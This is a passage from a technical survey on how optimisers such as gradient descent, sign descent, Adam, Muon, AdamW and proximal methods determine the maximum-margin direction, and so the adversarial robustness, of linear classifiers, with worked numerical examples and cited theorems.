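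The point (3, 4) shows how slow this can be. Suppose gradient descent starts at (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to (3, 4), with a step size of 0.04. Each update adds a multiple of (3, 4), so the starting vector stays in the weights, and the ℓ2 radius approaches its maximum of 5 only as the component along (3, 4) becomes much larger. After 1,000 steps, the loss is about 0.001 and the radius is 4.05. After a million steps, the loss is about 0.000001 and the radius is 4.70. Reaching 4.95 would take more than 10¹⁵ steps.

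The starting weights therefore do not affect the limit, but they can greatly affect the classifier someone actually uses. Starting at or near zero helps, as does training long after the model classifies every example correctly, because the radius is still growing.

A rising validation loss can be a misleading sign that training is finished. If the limiting classifier misclassifies even one validation example, the loss on that example grows with the weights, so the validation loss eventually rises like log t. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which their theorem for linear models does not cover. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend monitoring the validation error instead of the loss. For robustness in a linear model, computing the radius directly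 is better still.

Most of the delay comes from the shrinking steps, which normalisation prevents. In the example above, the first step has length 0.2, and if every later step were as long, the radius would pass 4.95 after 36 steps. This example is easier than usual because, with a single training point, the gradient always has the right direction. For the exponential loss in general, Soudry and colleagues report that a normalised scheme by Nacson and colleagues converges at a rate of log t/√t, which is still far faster than 1/log t.

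Sign descent with fixed steps is already normalised, so it avoids the slowdown. The theorem does not cover it as stated, because dividing by a gradient that goes to zero makes the step size unbounded. If we repeat the proof with small steps of constant length s, the curvature errors no longer add up to a finite amount, and the margin is only guaranteed to come within ½sB² of γ. If s instead shrinks to zero, slowly enough that the step lengths still sum to infinity, the guaranteed margin approaches γ. For sign descent, B is the largest ℓ1 norm of an input, which can be in the hundreds for an image, so s must be very small for the guaranteed margin to be close to γ.

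### Constant terms, mini-batches and squared loss

The theorem applies to classifiers of the form w·x. If a bias b is included as the weight of an extra input fixed at 1, gradient descent maximises the margin normalised by √(‖w‖₂² + b²) instead of ‖w‖₂, which can greatly reduce robustness. For example, if the inputs are one-dimensional, with a negative example at −1 and a positive example at 9, the most robust boundary is at 4, a distance of 5 from each. Gradient descent converges to w = 0.5 and b = −0.5, up to scale. This puts the boundary at 1, only 2 away from the negative example, because moving it further would require a larger |b| relative to w.

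Faghri and colleagues suggest subtracting the mean of the data before training. In this example, that moves the two points to −5 and 5, and gradient descent then finds the best boundary. But the remedy depends on the balance of the classes. With nine copies of the negative example and one of the positive, the mean is already zero, so subtracting it changes nothing and the radius stays at 2.

Most training also computes each gradient on a mini-batch, a small random subset of the examples. Gradient descent still converges to the same direction, since mini-batch gradients average out to the full gradient. Soudry and colleagues observed this with mini-batches and also with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. Nacson and colleagues later proved it for mini-batches.

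The signs of single-example gradients may not average to the sign of the full gradient. Suppose the training points are (3, −1) and (−1, 3), both with label +1. The full gradient at zero points along (−1, −1), so sign descent moves along (1, 1) and reaches the largest possible ℓ1 radius, 2. If each step uses only one example, sign descent moves along (1, −1) for the first and (−1, 1) for the second. Weights that start at zero then always have the form (c, −c), and the two points score 4c and −4c. At every step, at least one point is not classified correctly, whatever the step sizes. Larger batches reduce this problem, but the guarantee for sign descent applies to the full gradient.

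The loss also matters. The squared loss, (w·x − y)², is smallest when every example has a score of exactly 1, so training ends at finite weights. Starting from zero, gradient descent stays within the combinations of the training inputs and reaches the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Maximising ℓ2 robustness instead means finding the smallest-norm weights that give every example a score of at least 1. If the points are (1, 0) and (4, 1), both with label +1, the weights (1, 0) give scores of 1 and 4 and have the largest possible ℓ2 radius, 1. The squared loss treats the score of 4 as an error, so gradient descent converges to (1, −3), where both scores are 1 and the radius is 0.32. The two solutions coincide when the smallest-norm weights with scores of at least 1 give every example a score of exactly 1.

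For other norms, steepest descent may not even find the exact fit with the smallest norm. Gunasekar and colleagues ran it in the ℓ4/3 norm on two examples with three coordinates and found that the solution depended on the step size and did not have the smallest norm even with infinitely small steps. They note that coordinate descent can also miss the smallest ℓ1 norm under the squared loss. Under this loss, the weights stop growing, so the early steps still affect the final classifier. Under the exponential loss, the weights grow without limit and the early steps become a vanishing share of the total.

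## Adam and Muon: what adaptive and matrix-based optimisers converge to

Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, is far more common in deep learning than plain sign descent or coordinate descent. Muon, a newer method that treats a layer's weights as a matrix, has become popular for training large language models. In linear models, idealised versions of both maximise a margin, so we can work out which attacks they resist. The result depends on details that look minor in the code, such as the constant of 0.00000001 in the denominator of Adam's update.

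### Adam's update

Let g be the gradient at step t. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then updates the weights by

w ← w − η·m / (√v + c),

where each weight has its own m and v. The numbers β₁ and β₂ set how long the averages remember past gradients. PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, sets them to 0.9 and 0.999 by default. The stability constant c, 10⁻⁸ by default, prevents division by zero. (Papers call it ε, which already stands for the attacker's budget here.) Standard Adam also rescales m and v to correct for their starting at zero, but this only matters early in training.

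Setting β₁ = β₂ = 0 removes the memory, so m is the current gradient g and √v is its absolute value. If c is also zero, every weight moves by η·g/|g|, which is η times the sign of its gradient. This is exactly sign descent, as Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) note in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*.

With memory, Adam still behaves like sign descent if the gradient changes little over the period that the averages cover. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved this in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, assuming that c is zero, the full gradient is used, β₁ ≤ β₂, and the learning rates shrink to zero slowly enough that they still sum to infinity. The steps then become so small that m approaches the gradient and √v approaches its absolute value. The rest of the proof resembles the one for steepest descent and shows that Adam's margin in the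 ℓ∞ weight norm approaches the largest possible value.

Full-batch Adam without c is therefore maximally robust to ℓ1 attacks, like sign descent. It also has the same weakness against ℓ∞ attacks.

Adam approaches its limit faster than gradient descent. If the learning rate falls like t⁻ᵃ with a below 1, Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap to the best margin shrinks like a power of t, with a best guaranteed rate of roughly t^(−1/3). The corresponding gap for gradient descent with fixed steps shrinks only like 1/log t.

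### The dispute over the stability constant

In 2021, Wang and colleagues had instead found that Adam maximises the ℓ2 margin, like gradient descent, when the constant c is kept. Gronich and Vardi (2026) point out in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* that this analysis also left out the momentum in the numerator. But a 2022 paper by Wang and others obtained the same limit for linear models with momentum.

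The theorems do not contradict each other, because c changes what Adam does once the gradients are tiny. Take a gradient proportional to (3, 4), no memory and c = 10⁻⁸. Leaving out the learning rate and the minus sign, the step is:

| Gradient | Adam's step | Nearly parallel to |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) × 10⁻⁶ | (0.997, 0.998) | (1, 1), the sign direction |
| (3, 4) × 10⁻⁸ | (0.75, 0.80) | neither |
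| (3, 4) × 10⁻¹⁰ | (0.029, 0.038) | (3, 4), the gradient |

When the gradient is much smaller than c, the denominator is almost the same for every weight, and Adam becomes gradient descent with a step size of η/c. On separable data the gradient goes to zero, so this eventually happens for any fixed c.

Zhang and colleagues argue that people seldom train long enough for c to matter, so a theorem without c describes practice better. They tested this on 50 random examples with 50 coordinates each. After a million steps, Adam with c = 10⁻⁸ and Adam without c behaved almost identically. Both approached the largest margin in the ℓ∞ weight norm, and neither reached the largest ℓ2 margin. Of ten random datasets, they used the one on which the two limits differed most, so the experiment shows the effect clearly but not how large it typically is.

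Their conclusion about the classifier is better supported than their reason for it. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) showed that Adam's updates can start to follow the gradient fairly early, while the classifier takes far longer to change. By the time c dominates, the weights have already grown large in the sign-descent direction. The later updates must add up to a comparable length to turn them, which takes a long time because the distance the weights move under gradient descent on separable data grows only logarithmically with time.

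The point (3, 4) shows how many steps can separate these two changes. Suppose Adam starts at zero, with no memory, a learning rate of 0.001, c = 10⁻⁸ and the exponential loss. At first both weights grow by 0.001 per step. The loss falls to 10⁻⁸ after about 2,700 steps, and after about 7,300 steps the ratio between the update's two coordinates is within 1% of the gradient's. The ℓ1 radius is then 6.88, still close to the 7 that sign descent reaches. Adam would need about 5.5 billion steps to reach a radius of 6.63, halfway between 7 and gradient descent's 6.25.

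Fan and Szepesvári proved a general version for full-batch Adam with a learning rate that falls like t⁻ᵃ. When a is between 1/3 and 1, the updates start to follow the gradient after a number of steps that grows like a power of log(1/c). If the two limits are different classifiers, getting part of the way to the best ℓ2 margin takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/c. When a = 1, the first step count grows like a power of 1/c and the second grows exponentially in a power of 1/c.

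They also ran Adam on eight synthetic datasets, each with 64 examples of 128 coordinates. At the smallest constant they tried, 10⁻¹¹, they measured the classifier when the update differed from a rescaled gradient by only about 6%. Even then, 83% of the gap in ℓ2 margin between the sign-descent and gradient-descent solutions remained.

For linear models trained on full batches with the default constant c, the ℓ∞ weight norm therefore describes the classifier people get in practice, because they would almost never train long enough to reach the ℓ2 limit. Fan and colleagues saw the same two phases with several classes and called the time needed for the second phase unrealistically long. A much larger c would make the second phase start earlier.

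The limit can also lie between the two. *Stability Annealing Selects the Implicit Bias of Smoothed Sign Descent* (2026) studies what happens when c shrinks during training. For the exponential loss and Adam without memory, how fast c shrinks determines which separating direction the weights approach. The theorem does not cover Adam with its running averages.

### One example at a time

The theorem without c also assumes that every step uses the whole training set. Using mini-batches instead does not change the limit of gradient descent, but Baek, Song and Yun (2025) found in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* that it can change Adam's. They left out c and studied the extreme case in which Adam processes one example per step, in a fixed order.

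The difference comes from the denominator. Full-batch Adam sums the gradients of all the examples before squaring, whereas Adam with one example per step squares each example's gradient and averages the squares. If β₂ is close to 1, the denominator hardly changes during a pass through the data, so the steps of one pass add up to roughly the full gradient divided, coordinate by coordinate, by the root of the summed squares. Gradients that cancel in the numerator still have squares that add up in the denominator, so the result is not the sign of the full gradient.

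One of their datasets makes this easy to see. It has four examples, all with label +1:

(1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3), (4, −4, 4, −4).

At zero weights, the gradient step summed over the examples points along (10, 2, 4, −8), so full-batch Adam moves along (1, 1, 1, −1). Adam run on one example at a time instead scales each coordinate using the squares of the individual examples' entries, which add up to 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30 in every coordinate. It therefore divides all the coordinates by the same number and moves along (10, 2, 4, −8), as gradient descent does.

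Baek and colleagues proved that one-example Adam converges to the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier whenever the coordinates within each example have equal magnitudes, as they do here. The proof assumes that the loss goes to zero and that the learning rate falls at a suitable speed. Solving both margin problems for these four examples gives the effect on robustness:

| Limit | Radius in ℓ1 | Radius in ℓ2 |
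|---|---|---|
| Full-batch Adam | **3** | at most 1.80 |
| One-example Adam | 2.53 | **1.85** |

Changing only the batch size thus costs about 16% of the ℓ1 radius and gains a little in ℓ2.

Most data lack this structure, and the limit then depends on the dataset. For β₂ close to 1, Baek and colleagues analysed a simplified version of the algorithm, assuming that its direction converges. They found that this direction maximises a margin in a weighted ℓ2 norm, with weights that depend on the training examples nearest the boundary. On ten random examples with 50 coordinates, one-example Adam reached the direction they predicted, which differed from both standard ones. But on another dataset, in which each example had one large coordinate of its own, it reached the largest margin in the ℓ∞ weight norm. Their theory does not cover batches of intermediate size, which most people use, so we cannot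 yet determine Adam's threat norm from the choice of optimiser alone.

Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, is more predictable. Sign descent on single examples can fail completely, as the points (3, −1) and (−1, 3) showed earlier, but Signum averages the gradients before it takes the sign. When the two points have equal losses and alternate, the averaged gradient increases both weights if the momentum parameter β is above 1/3, so Signum moves along (1, 1). Baek and colleagues proved that for any batch size, Signum comes arbitrarily close to the largest margin in the ℓ∞ weight norm if β is close enough to 1. With 50,000 examples in batches of 125, the theorem requires β to be above 0.999998, but 0.99 was enough in their experiment with ten examples.

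### Muon's update

A linear classifier for several classes has one weight vector per class. These vectors are the rows of a matrix W, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score in Wx, where x is the input. Gradient descent and Adam treat W as a long list of numbers, while Muon uses its matrix structure.

Muon averages past gradients into a momentum matrix M. Like any matrix, M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are perpendicular output directions, and Σ contains the singular values, the factors by which M stretches the input directions. The largest singular value is the spectral norm of M. Muon replaces M with its polar factor, UVᵀ, which keeps the directions but sets every non-zero singular value to one. It then changes the weights by −η·UVᵀ.

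For example, let M have rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It stretches the direction (1, 1) by 4 and the direction (1, −1) by 2. Leaving out the minus sign, the three methods move along:

| Method | Rows of the update | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 4 and 2 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 and 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 |

Gradient descent moves twice as far along the stronger direction, sign descent ignores the weaker one, and Muon gives both the same weight.

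The polar factor has the largest inner product with M of any matrix whose spectral norm is at most 1. Muon without momentum is therefore normalised steepest descent in the spectral norm, also called spectral descent, so we would expect it to maximise a margin in that norm.

Fan and colleagues proved this for separable data with several classes and the cross-entropy loss. An example's lead is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and the margin is the smallest lead in the training set divided by a norm of W. Spectral descent maximises the margin in the spectral norm, while sign descent and Adam without c maximise it in the max-norm, the largest absolute entry of W. With a suitable learning rate, the gap to the best margin shrinks like t^(−1/2) for spectral and sign descent and t^(−1/3) for Adam, and Adam's rate does not depend on the number of classes.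 Gronich and Vardi credit the same group with extending the spectral result to include Muon's momentum, and Gronich and Vardi extended it to some non-linear networks.

### Muon with approximate polar factors

These results assume an exact polar factor, which is expensive to compute for large matrices. The usual implementation divides M by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) plus a stability constant of 10⁻⁷. It then applies the polynomial

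p(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

to the singular values five times, which brings most of them near one.

Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that with these approximations Muon converges to the same direction as gradient descent on separable linear data, as long as the step size is small enough. The mechanism resembles Adam's. Once the gradient is far below 10⁻⁷, the singular values are tiny after the division, so only the first term of the polynomial matters. Each round then multiplies them by 3.4445, and five rounds by about 485. Since every singular value grows by the same factor, the update is proportional to the gradient. For example, if the singular values of M are 4 × 10⁻¹² and 2 × 10⁻¹², those of the update are about 0.019 and 0.010, still in a ratio of two to one.

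Removing the stability constant does not fix this. Wu and colleagues consider a single training input that is itself a matrix, with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Gradient descent keeps this 2 to 1 ratio in the weights, while exact Muon makes the two diagonal weights equal. Applying the polynomial five times gives about 0.69 and 1.11, so the weaker direction ends up with the larger weight. The resulting weight matrix maximises neither margin. They also show that Muon can recover the spectral margin if the number of applications grows logarithmically during training.

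Like the ℓ2 limit for Adam, the gradient-descent limit for Muon describes training that continues indefinitely. Training may stop well before reaching that limit, and exact Muon may better describe the earlier steps.

### What a spectral margin guarantees

For two classes, the largest margin in the right norm means the largest robust radius. With more classes, a margin in the spectral norm gives a guarantee against ℓ2 attacks, but the guarantee can be smaller than the true radius. To derive it, take two classes a and b and a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε:

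1. The perturbation changes the scores by Wδ, so it changes the difference between the scores of a and b by (e_a − e_b)·Wδ, where e_a has a 1 in position a and zeros elsewhere.
2. An inner product is at most the product of the two lengths. The length of e_a − e_b is √2, so the change is at most √2·‖Wδ‖₂.
3. W stretches no vector by more than its spectral norm ‖W‖, so ‖Wδ‖₂ ≤ ε‖W‖.

The difference therefore changes by at most √2·ε‖W‖. If every training example has a lead of at least γ‖W‖, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than γ/√2 can change a prediction.

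The ℓ2 distance from an example to the boundary between its class a and another class b is the difference between the two scores divided by ‖w_a − w_b‖₂, where w_a and w_b are the rows of W for those classes. This denominator varies from pair to pair, while the spectral norm is one number for the whole matrix. With two classes there is only one pair, and the smallest spectral norm that allows a given difference w_a − w_b is ‖w_a − w_b‖₂/√2, so maximising the spectral margin also maximises the ℓ2 radius.

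With three classes this can fail. Take a single training example, x = (1, 0), in class 1, and two classifiers:

| | Row for class 1 | Row for class 2 | Row for class 3 | Spectral norm | ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | (0.67, 0) | (−0.33, 0) | (−0.33, 0) | 0.82 | **1** |
| Classifier B | (0.67, 0) | (−0.33, 0.58) | (−0.33, −0.58) | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Classifiers A and B both have a lead of 1 and the smallest spectral norm that allows it, so both have the largest possible spectral margin, about 1.22. This guarantees each a radius of at least 1.22/√2, or about 0.87. Classifier B has exactly this radius. Classifier A has a radius of 1, which is the largest possible because it equals the distance from x to the origin.

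Exact Muon started from zero would find classifier A, because every gradient is a multiple of A. But this is specific to the example, and a theorem that guarantees only the largest spectral margin cannot rule out B. A has a smaller Frobenius norm than B (0.82 versus 1.15), so gradient descent converges to A from any starting point.

The same derivation works with the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. The best guarantee from a spectral margin is therefore at least as large as the best one from a Frobenius margin. But both guarantees are only lower bounds on the radius, so the classifier with the larger guarantee may still have the smaller radius.

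For Adam and sign descent, the matching guarantee is against ℓ1 attacks. An ℓ1 perturbation of size ε changes a score difference by at most ε times the largest absolute entry of w_a − w_b. That entry is at most twice the largest absolute entry of W, so a max-norm margin of γ guarantees an ℓ1 radius of at least γ/2.

The spectral guarantee is much weaker when the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same factor of √2 in a bound for multi-layer networks and converts the bound to other threat norms. An ℓ1 perturbation is never longer in ℓ2 than in ℓ1, so the guaranteed radius stays at γ/√2. An ℓ∞ perturbation can be √d times as long in ℓ2 as in ℓ∞, so the guaranteed radius falls to γ/√(2d).

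## Proximal methods and explicit regularisation

Steepest descent, Adam and Muon reach a large margin in some weight norm, although that norm appears nowhere in the loss. Explicit regularisation writes the norm into the objective. Instead of minimising the average training loss L(w) alone, training minimises

L(w) + λ‖w‖,

where the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. On separable data, a tiny λ leads to the same classifiers as the matching optimisers. Apart from ties, the algorithm that solves the problem then affects only the speed.

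### The proximal gradient step

Plain gradient descent handles this objective badly because solutions often lie at points where the norm is not differentiable. The ℓ1 norm has no gradient where a weight is zero, and the ℓ∞ norm has none where two weights tie for the largest magnitude.

The proximal gradient method treats the loss and the penalty separately. It first takes an ordinary gradient step on the loss, u = w − η∇L(w). It then replaces u with the vector v that minimises

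½‖v − u‖₂² + τ‖v‖, where τ = ηλ.

The first term keeps v close to u, and the second pulls v towards zero. The map from u to v is the norm's proximal operator, which has a simple form for each of the three norms.

- **ℓ1:** The problem splits into a separate one for each coordinate. If uⱼ is positive, the slope in vⱼ is vⱼ − uⱼ + τ, which is zero at vⱼ = uⱼ − τ. If that value is negative, the best choice is zero. Every coordinate therefore moves towards zero by τ and stops if it gets there.
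- **ℓ2:** Among all vectors of length s, the closest to u points in the same direction. This leaves ½(s − ‖u‖₂)² + τs, which is smallest at s = ‖u‖₂ − τ, or at zero if that is negative.
- **ℓ∞:** Suppose no coordinate of v may exceed a cap. The closest such v cuts the larger coordinates of u down to the cap and leaves the rest alone. Lowering the cap slightly saves τ per unit in the penalty and costs the total amount already cut off, so the best cap removes exactly τ in total. (If ‖u‖₁ is at most τ, v is zero.)

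| Penalty | Result for u = (3, 4), τ = 1 | Part removed |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (2, 3) | (1, 1) |
| ℓ2 | (2.4, 3.2) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| ℓ∞ | (3, 3) | (0, 1) |

At the minimum, the part removed is u − v = τg, where g has dual norm 1 and g·v = ‖v‖. It is therefore also an attack, the perturbation of size τ that changes the score of v the most. The ℓ1 penalty removes an ℓ∞ perturbation, which changes every coordinate, and the ℓ∞ penalty removes an ℓ1 perturbation, which can be confined to one.

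### Letting the penalty vanish

Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* (2004) that on separable data the direction of the penalised solution converges to the maximum-margin direction for the penalty's norm as λ goes to zero. If several directions tie for the largest margin, every limit point is one of them. Their proof covers ℓp norms, and Faghri and colleagues observed that it works for any norm.

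For the exponential loss, a short comparison shows why. Let w be the solution for some λ, with norm K and smallest score s, and let R be the largest possible margin in the penalty's norm.

1. Rescale a maximum-margin classifier to norm K. It gives every example a score of at least RK, so its average loss is at most exp(−RK).
2. This classifier has the same penalty as w, so the loss of w cannot be higher.
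3. The nearest example alone adds exp(−s)/n to the average loss of w. Therefore exp(−s)/n ≤ exp(−RK).

Taking logarithms and dividing by K gives

s/K ≥ R − (log n)/K.

As λ falls, the solution can afford larger weights to lower the loss, so K grows without limit and the margin approaches R.

The robustness corollary of Faghri and colleagues follows because s/K is the robust radius in the dual norm. As the penalty vanishes, an ℓ1 penalty makes the classifier maximally robust to ℓ∞ attacks, an ℓ2 penalty to ℓ2 attacks, and an ℓ∞ penalty to ℓ1 attacks.

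The loss must fall fast enough for this to work. Rosset and colleagues require that, for any fixed fraction a, the ratio of the loss at a score of t(1 − a) to the loss at t grows without bound as t grows. The exponential and logistic losses meet this condition, but the loss 1/z does not. Faghri and colleagues omit the condition when they restate the theorem, which makes their version too broad.

The earlier dataset of 100 examples illustrates the problem. It amounts to 99 examples at (1, 0) and one at (−1, 1), all with label +1, and the largest achievable ℓ2 radius is 0.45. With the loss 1/z for positive scores, doubling the weights halves every loss, so the regularised solution has the same direction for every λ, and its radius is only 0.09.

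Dropping the penalty and running gradient descent would not help. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) shows that, for convex losses that decrease strictly to zero, gradient descent converges to a direction if and only if the ℓ2-regularised solutions do, and the two directions are the same.

### How small the penalty must be

A fixed positive λ generally does not give the maximum-margin classifier, as Soudry and colleagues point out. Under the exponential loss, the approach to it is also slow. The bound above leaves a gap of (log n)/K, and K grows only like log(1/λ). In the dataset of 100 examples with an ℓ2 penalty, setting the derivatives to zero gives:

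| λ | Weights | ℓ2 radius | Equivalent ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | (3.0, 2.3) | none: one example misclassified | 0.500 |
| 0.001 | (6.6, 9.1) | 0.22 | 0.453 |
| 10⁻⁷ | (15.8, 27.5) | 0.37 | 0.448 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | (34.2, 64.3) | 0.41 | 0.447 |

The last column links the penalty to adversarial training. Under the exponential loss, the worst perturbation multiplies every example's loss by exp(ε‖w‖), so adversarial training minimises log L(w) + ε‖w‖. Comparing the derivatives of the two objectives shows that the penalised solution also solves the adversarial training problem with ε = λ/L(w). The first row is the classifier that adversarial training found at ε = 0.5, at the expense of the last example.

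This ratio is the average distance of the examples from the boundary, weighted by their losses. It never falls below R, and it approaches R as λ shrinks because the nearest examples then account for almost all of the loss. The user only has to make λ small, instead of searching for R as adversarial training requires.

With the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), any λ below about 0.011 gives exactly the maximally robust direction, (1, 2), on the same dataset. The loss is zero once every score reaches 1, so with a small enough penalty, the solution has the smallest weights that achieve this.

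Rosset and colleagues suspected that models would usually predict new data better if the penalty λ stayed positive than if it shrank to zero, although they had also seen the limit work reasonably well.

### Penalised and unpenalised training compared

Faghri and colleagues solved the penalised problems with proximal gradient methods on the random linear data they had used to compare optimisers. They tried 15 values of λ between 10⁻⁷ and 10. For each attack, the matching penalty gave the largest robust radius, as the matching optimiser had.

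A small gap remained between the ℓ1 penalty and the convex solver. Faghri and colleagues attribute it to numerical errors that prevented training with even smaller penalties. The logarithmic dependence on λ would produce such a gap even with exact arithmetic.

The reported timings give little information about how much running time a penalty adds. Runs with a proximal method or a line search took up to 20 minutes on two processor cores, and the other runs took less than two minutes. But unpenalised gradient descent used a line search, so it is in the slower group too. The figures are upper limits for whole runs, not the time each method needed to reach a given radius.

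On CIFAR-10, Faghri and colleagues tested TRADES, a relative of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the clean loss for how much the predicted probabilities change under the worst perturbation within ε. They trained a wide residual network, a type of deep image classifier, for 200 epochs. Robustness fell as they reduced the penalty's coefficient, even with the best training ε.

The linear result gave some reason to expect otherwise. In a linear model, a perturbation of size ε can change the score by at most ε times the dual norm of the weights, so a penalty on the largest change is a norm penalty. A deep network has no single weight norm that determines this change, and TRADES penalises changes in probabilities instead of scores. With a coefficient near zero, training may also follow the clean loss almost entirely and not get close to the penalised optimum within 200 epochs. Faghri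 and colleagues conjecture that smaller coefficients would help given enough capacity and training time, but their experiment gives no evidence for this.

*Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proved that, for deep networks trained with a logistic loss and a penalty on the weights, the margin at the global minimum approaches the largest possible as the penalty shrinks to zero. Because the problem is non-convex, training may not find that minimum.

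### Mirror descent

We can also write an ordinary gradient step as a proximal problem, in which the new weights v minimise η∇L(w)·v + ½‖v − w‖₂². Mirror descent replaces the squared distance with

D(v, w) = ψ(v) − ψ(w) − ∇ψ(w)·(v − w),

where ψ is a convex function that the user chooses. Setting the derivative to zero gives ∇ψ(v) = ∇ψ(w) − η∇L(w), so the gradients add up in ∇ψ(w) instead of in w. With ψ(w) = ½‖w‖₂², this is gradient descent.

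With ψ(w) = Σ|wⱼ|ᵖ/p, training from zero on the single point (3, 4) keeps ∇ψ(w) a multiple of (3, 4), so the weights are proportional to 3 and 4 raised to the power 1/(p − 1). With p = 1.1, the direction is about (0.06, 1), and the ℓ∞ radius is 3.95 out of a possible 4. With p = 10, the direction is about (0.97, 1), and the ℓ1 radius is 6.91 out of a possible 7. Increasing p therefore moves the classifier from near that of coordinate descent towards that of sign descent.

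Faghri and colleagues credit Gunasekar and colleagues with proving that mirror descent, like steepest descent, tends towards minimum-norm solutions. Under the squared loss, mirror descent is more predictable than steepest descent because ∇ψ(w) remains a combination of the training inputs. Mirror descent started from zero can therefore converge only to the exact fit with the smallest ψ, whatever the step size.

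### Weight decay as a limit on the norm

Weight decay shrinks all the weights by a small fraction at every step. AdamW, a version of Adam that is common in language-model training, keeps this shrinkage separate from Adam's own update:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η·m/√v.

An ℓ2 penalty in the loss would behave differently, because Adam would divide the penalty's gradient by √v as well.

Sign descent with weight decay shows what the shrinkage does. We can write its step as

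w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηλ·(−sign(∇L)/λ).

The new weights are a weighted average of the old weights and the corner of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/λ where the linear approximation of the loss is lowest. This update is a step of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard way to minimise a function within a convex set. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, Xie and Li (2024) proved that the same equivalence holds for normalised steepest descent in any norm if the weights start inside the ball. If they start outside, the excess norm shrinks exponentially.

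Xie and Li proved that if AdamW's weights converge, the limit is a KKT point of the problem of minimising the loss subject to ‖w‖∞ ≤ 1/λ, meaning that it satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. For a convex loss this point is the constrained minimum, but for a deep network it need not be. The proof assumes full batches, no stability constant, β₁ ≤ β₂ and learning rates that never increase but sum to infinity. They also give an example with β₁ > β₂ in which AdamW converges to a point that is not a KKT point.

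For a linear classifier with the exponential loss, the earlier comparison applies with K = 1/λ, so the ℓ1 radius of the constrained minimum is at least R − λ log n. The gap λ log n shrinks in proportion to λ, much faster than the gap under an added penalty.

The stability constant c can prevent AdamW from reaching this solution. Suppose it trains on the point (3, 4) with no memory, a learning rate of 0.001, λ = 0.01 and c = 10⁻⁸. Without c, the weights would approach (100, 100), where the loss is e⁻⁷⁰⁰. With c, the gradient updates shrink once the gradient is far below 10⁻⁸, but weight decay continues. The two balance at about (2.8, 3.7). These weights point in nearly the same direction as gradient descent's, and their ℓ1 radius is 6.27, compared with 7 at (100, 100).

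This also happens much sooner than in plain Adam. The radius falls halfway from 7 to 6.25, the value for gradient descent, after about 50,000 steps with weight decay, compared with 5.5 billion without it. Weight decay steadily erases the early sign-descent steps, which plain Adam keeps. If the gradients stay far above c, as they may when the model does not fit its data perfectly, the ℓ∞ ball remains a good description.

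Muon with weight decay has a similar limit in the spectral norm. Chen, Li and Liu (2025) proved in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that it converges to KKT points of the problem of minimising the loss subject to a spectral norm of at most 1/λ. Their analysis includes momentum and mini-batch noise, and they prove convergence, which Xie and Li assume. The proof requires exact polar factors, a smooth loss and suitably shrinking learning rates.

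They also assume that the loss reaches its minimum at finite weights. The logistic loss on separable data never does, so their theorem does not directly cover separable classification. Still, the limit on the spectral norm guarantees some robustness in a linear classifier. By the earlier bound, no ℓ2 perturbation of size ε can change the predicted label of an example whose lead exceeds √2·ε/λ.

### Early stopping in linear regression

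Stopping gradient descent early also keeps the weights small. In separable classification this usually reduces robustness, because the margin is still growing when training stops. In regression, where the model predicts a number, the scale of the weights also affects robustness.

Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, studied a model w trained on unlimited data with Gaussian inputs, whose true weights are w₀. Let E be the model's root-mean-square error on clean inputs. An attacker with budget ε can shift every prediction by ε‖w‖* in whichever direction increases the error, so the expected squared error under attack is

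E² + ε²‖w‖*² + 2√(2/π)·ε·E·‖w‖*.

Full training reduces E to zero but leaves ‖w‖* at ‖w₀‖*. For ℓ2 attacks, suppose the coordinates are independent with variance 1 and ‖w₀‖₂ = 1. Gradient descent with tiny steps from zero then reaches (1 − e⁻ᵗ)w₀ at time t. At ε = 1, full training gives an attacked error of 1, while stopping when the weights are half of w₀ gives 0.90. Full training is best when ε is below about 0.80, and zero weights are best when it is above about 1.25.

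When the coordinates are correlated or differ in variance, Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that the best stopping time gives an error under attack of at most 1.6862 times the lowest possible. Stopping at time t works much like a squared ℓ2 penalty proportional to 1/t. Since t still has to be chosen for each ε, early stopping does not remove the tuning that adversarial training needs.

The guarantee can fail completely for other threat norms. Scetbon and Dohmatob consider attacks that can change some coordinates more easily than others. In one example with two independent coordinates, the true weights are (0.1, 1), and a budget of 1 lets the attacker change the first coordinate by up to 10 but the second by only 0.1. The best model on gradient descent's path has an error of 0.91 under attack, compared with 0.036 for the weights (0, 1), which ignore the vulnerable coordinate. Gradient descent from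 zero never gets near these weights because it learns both coordinates at the same rate.

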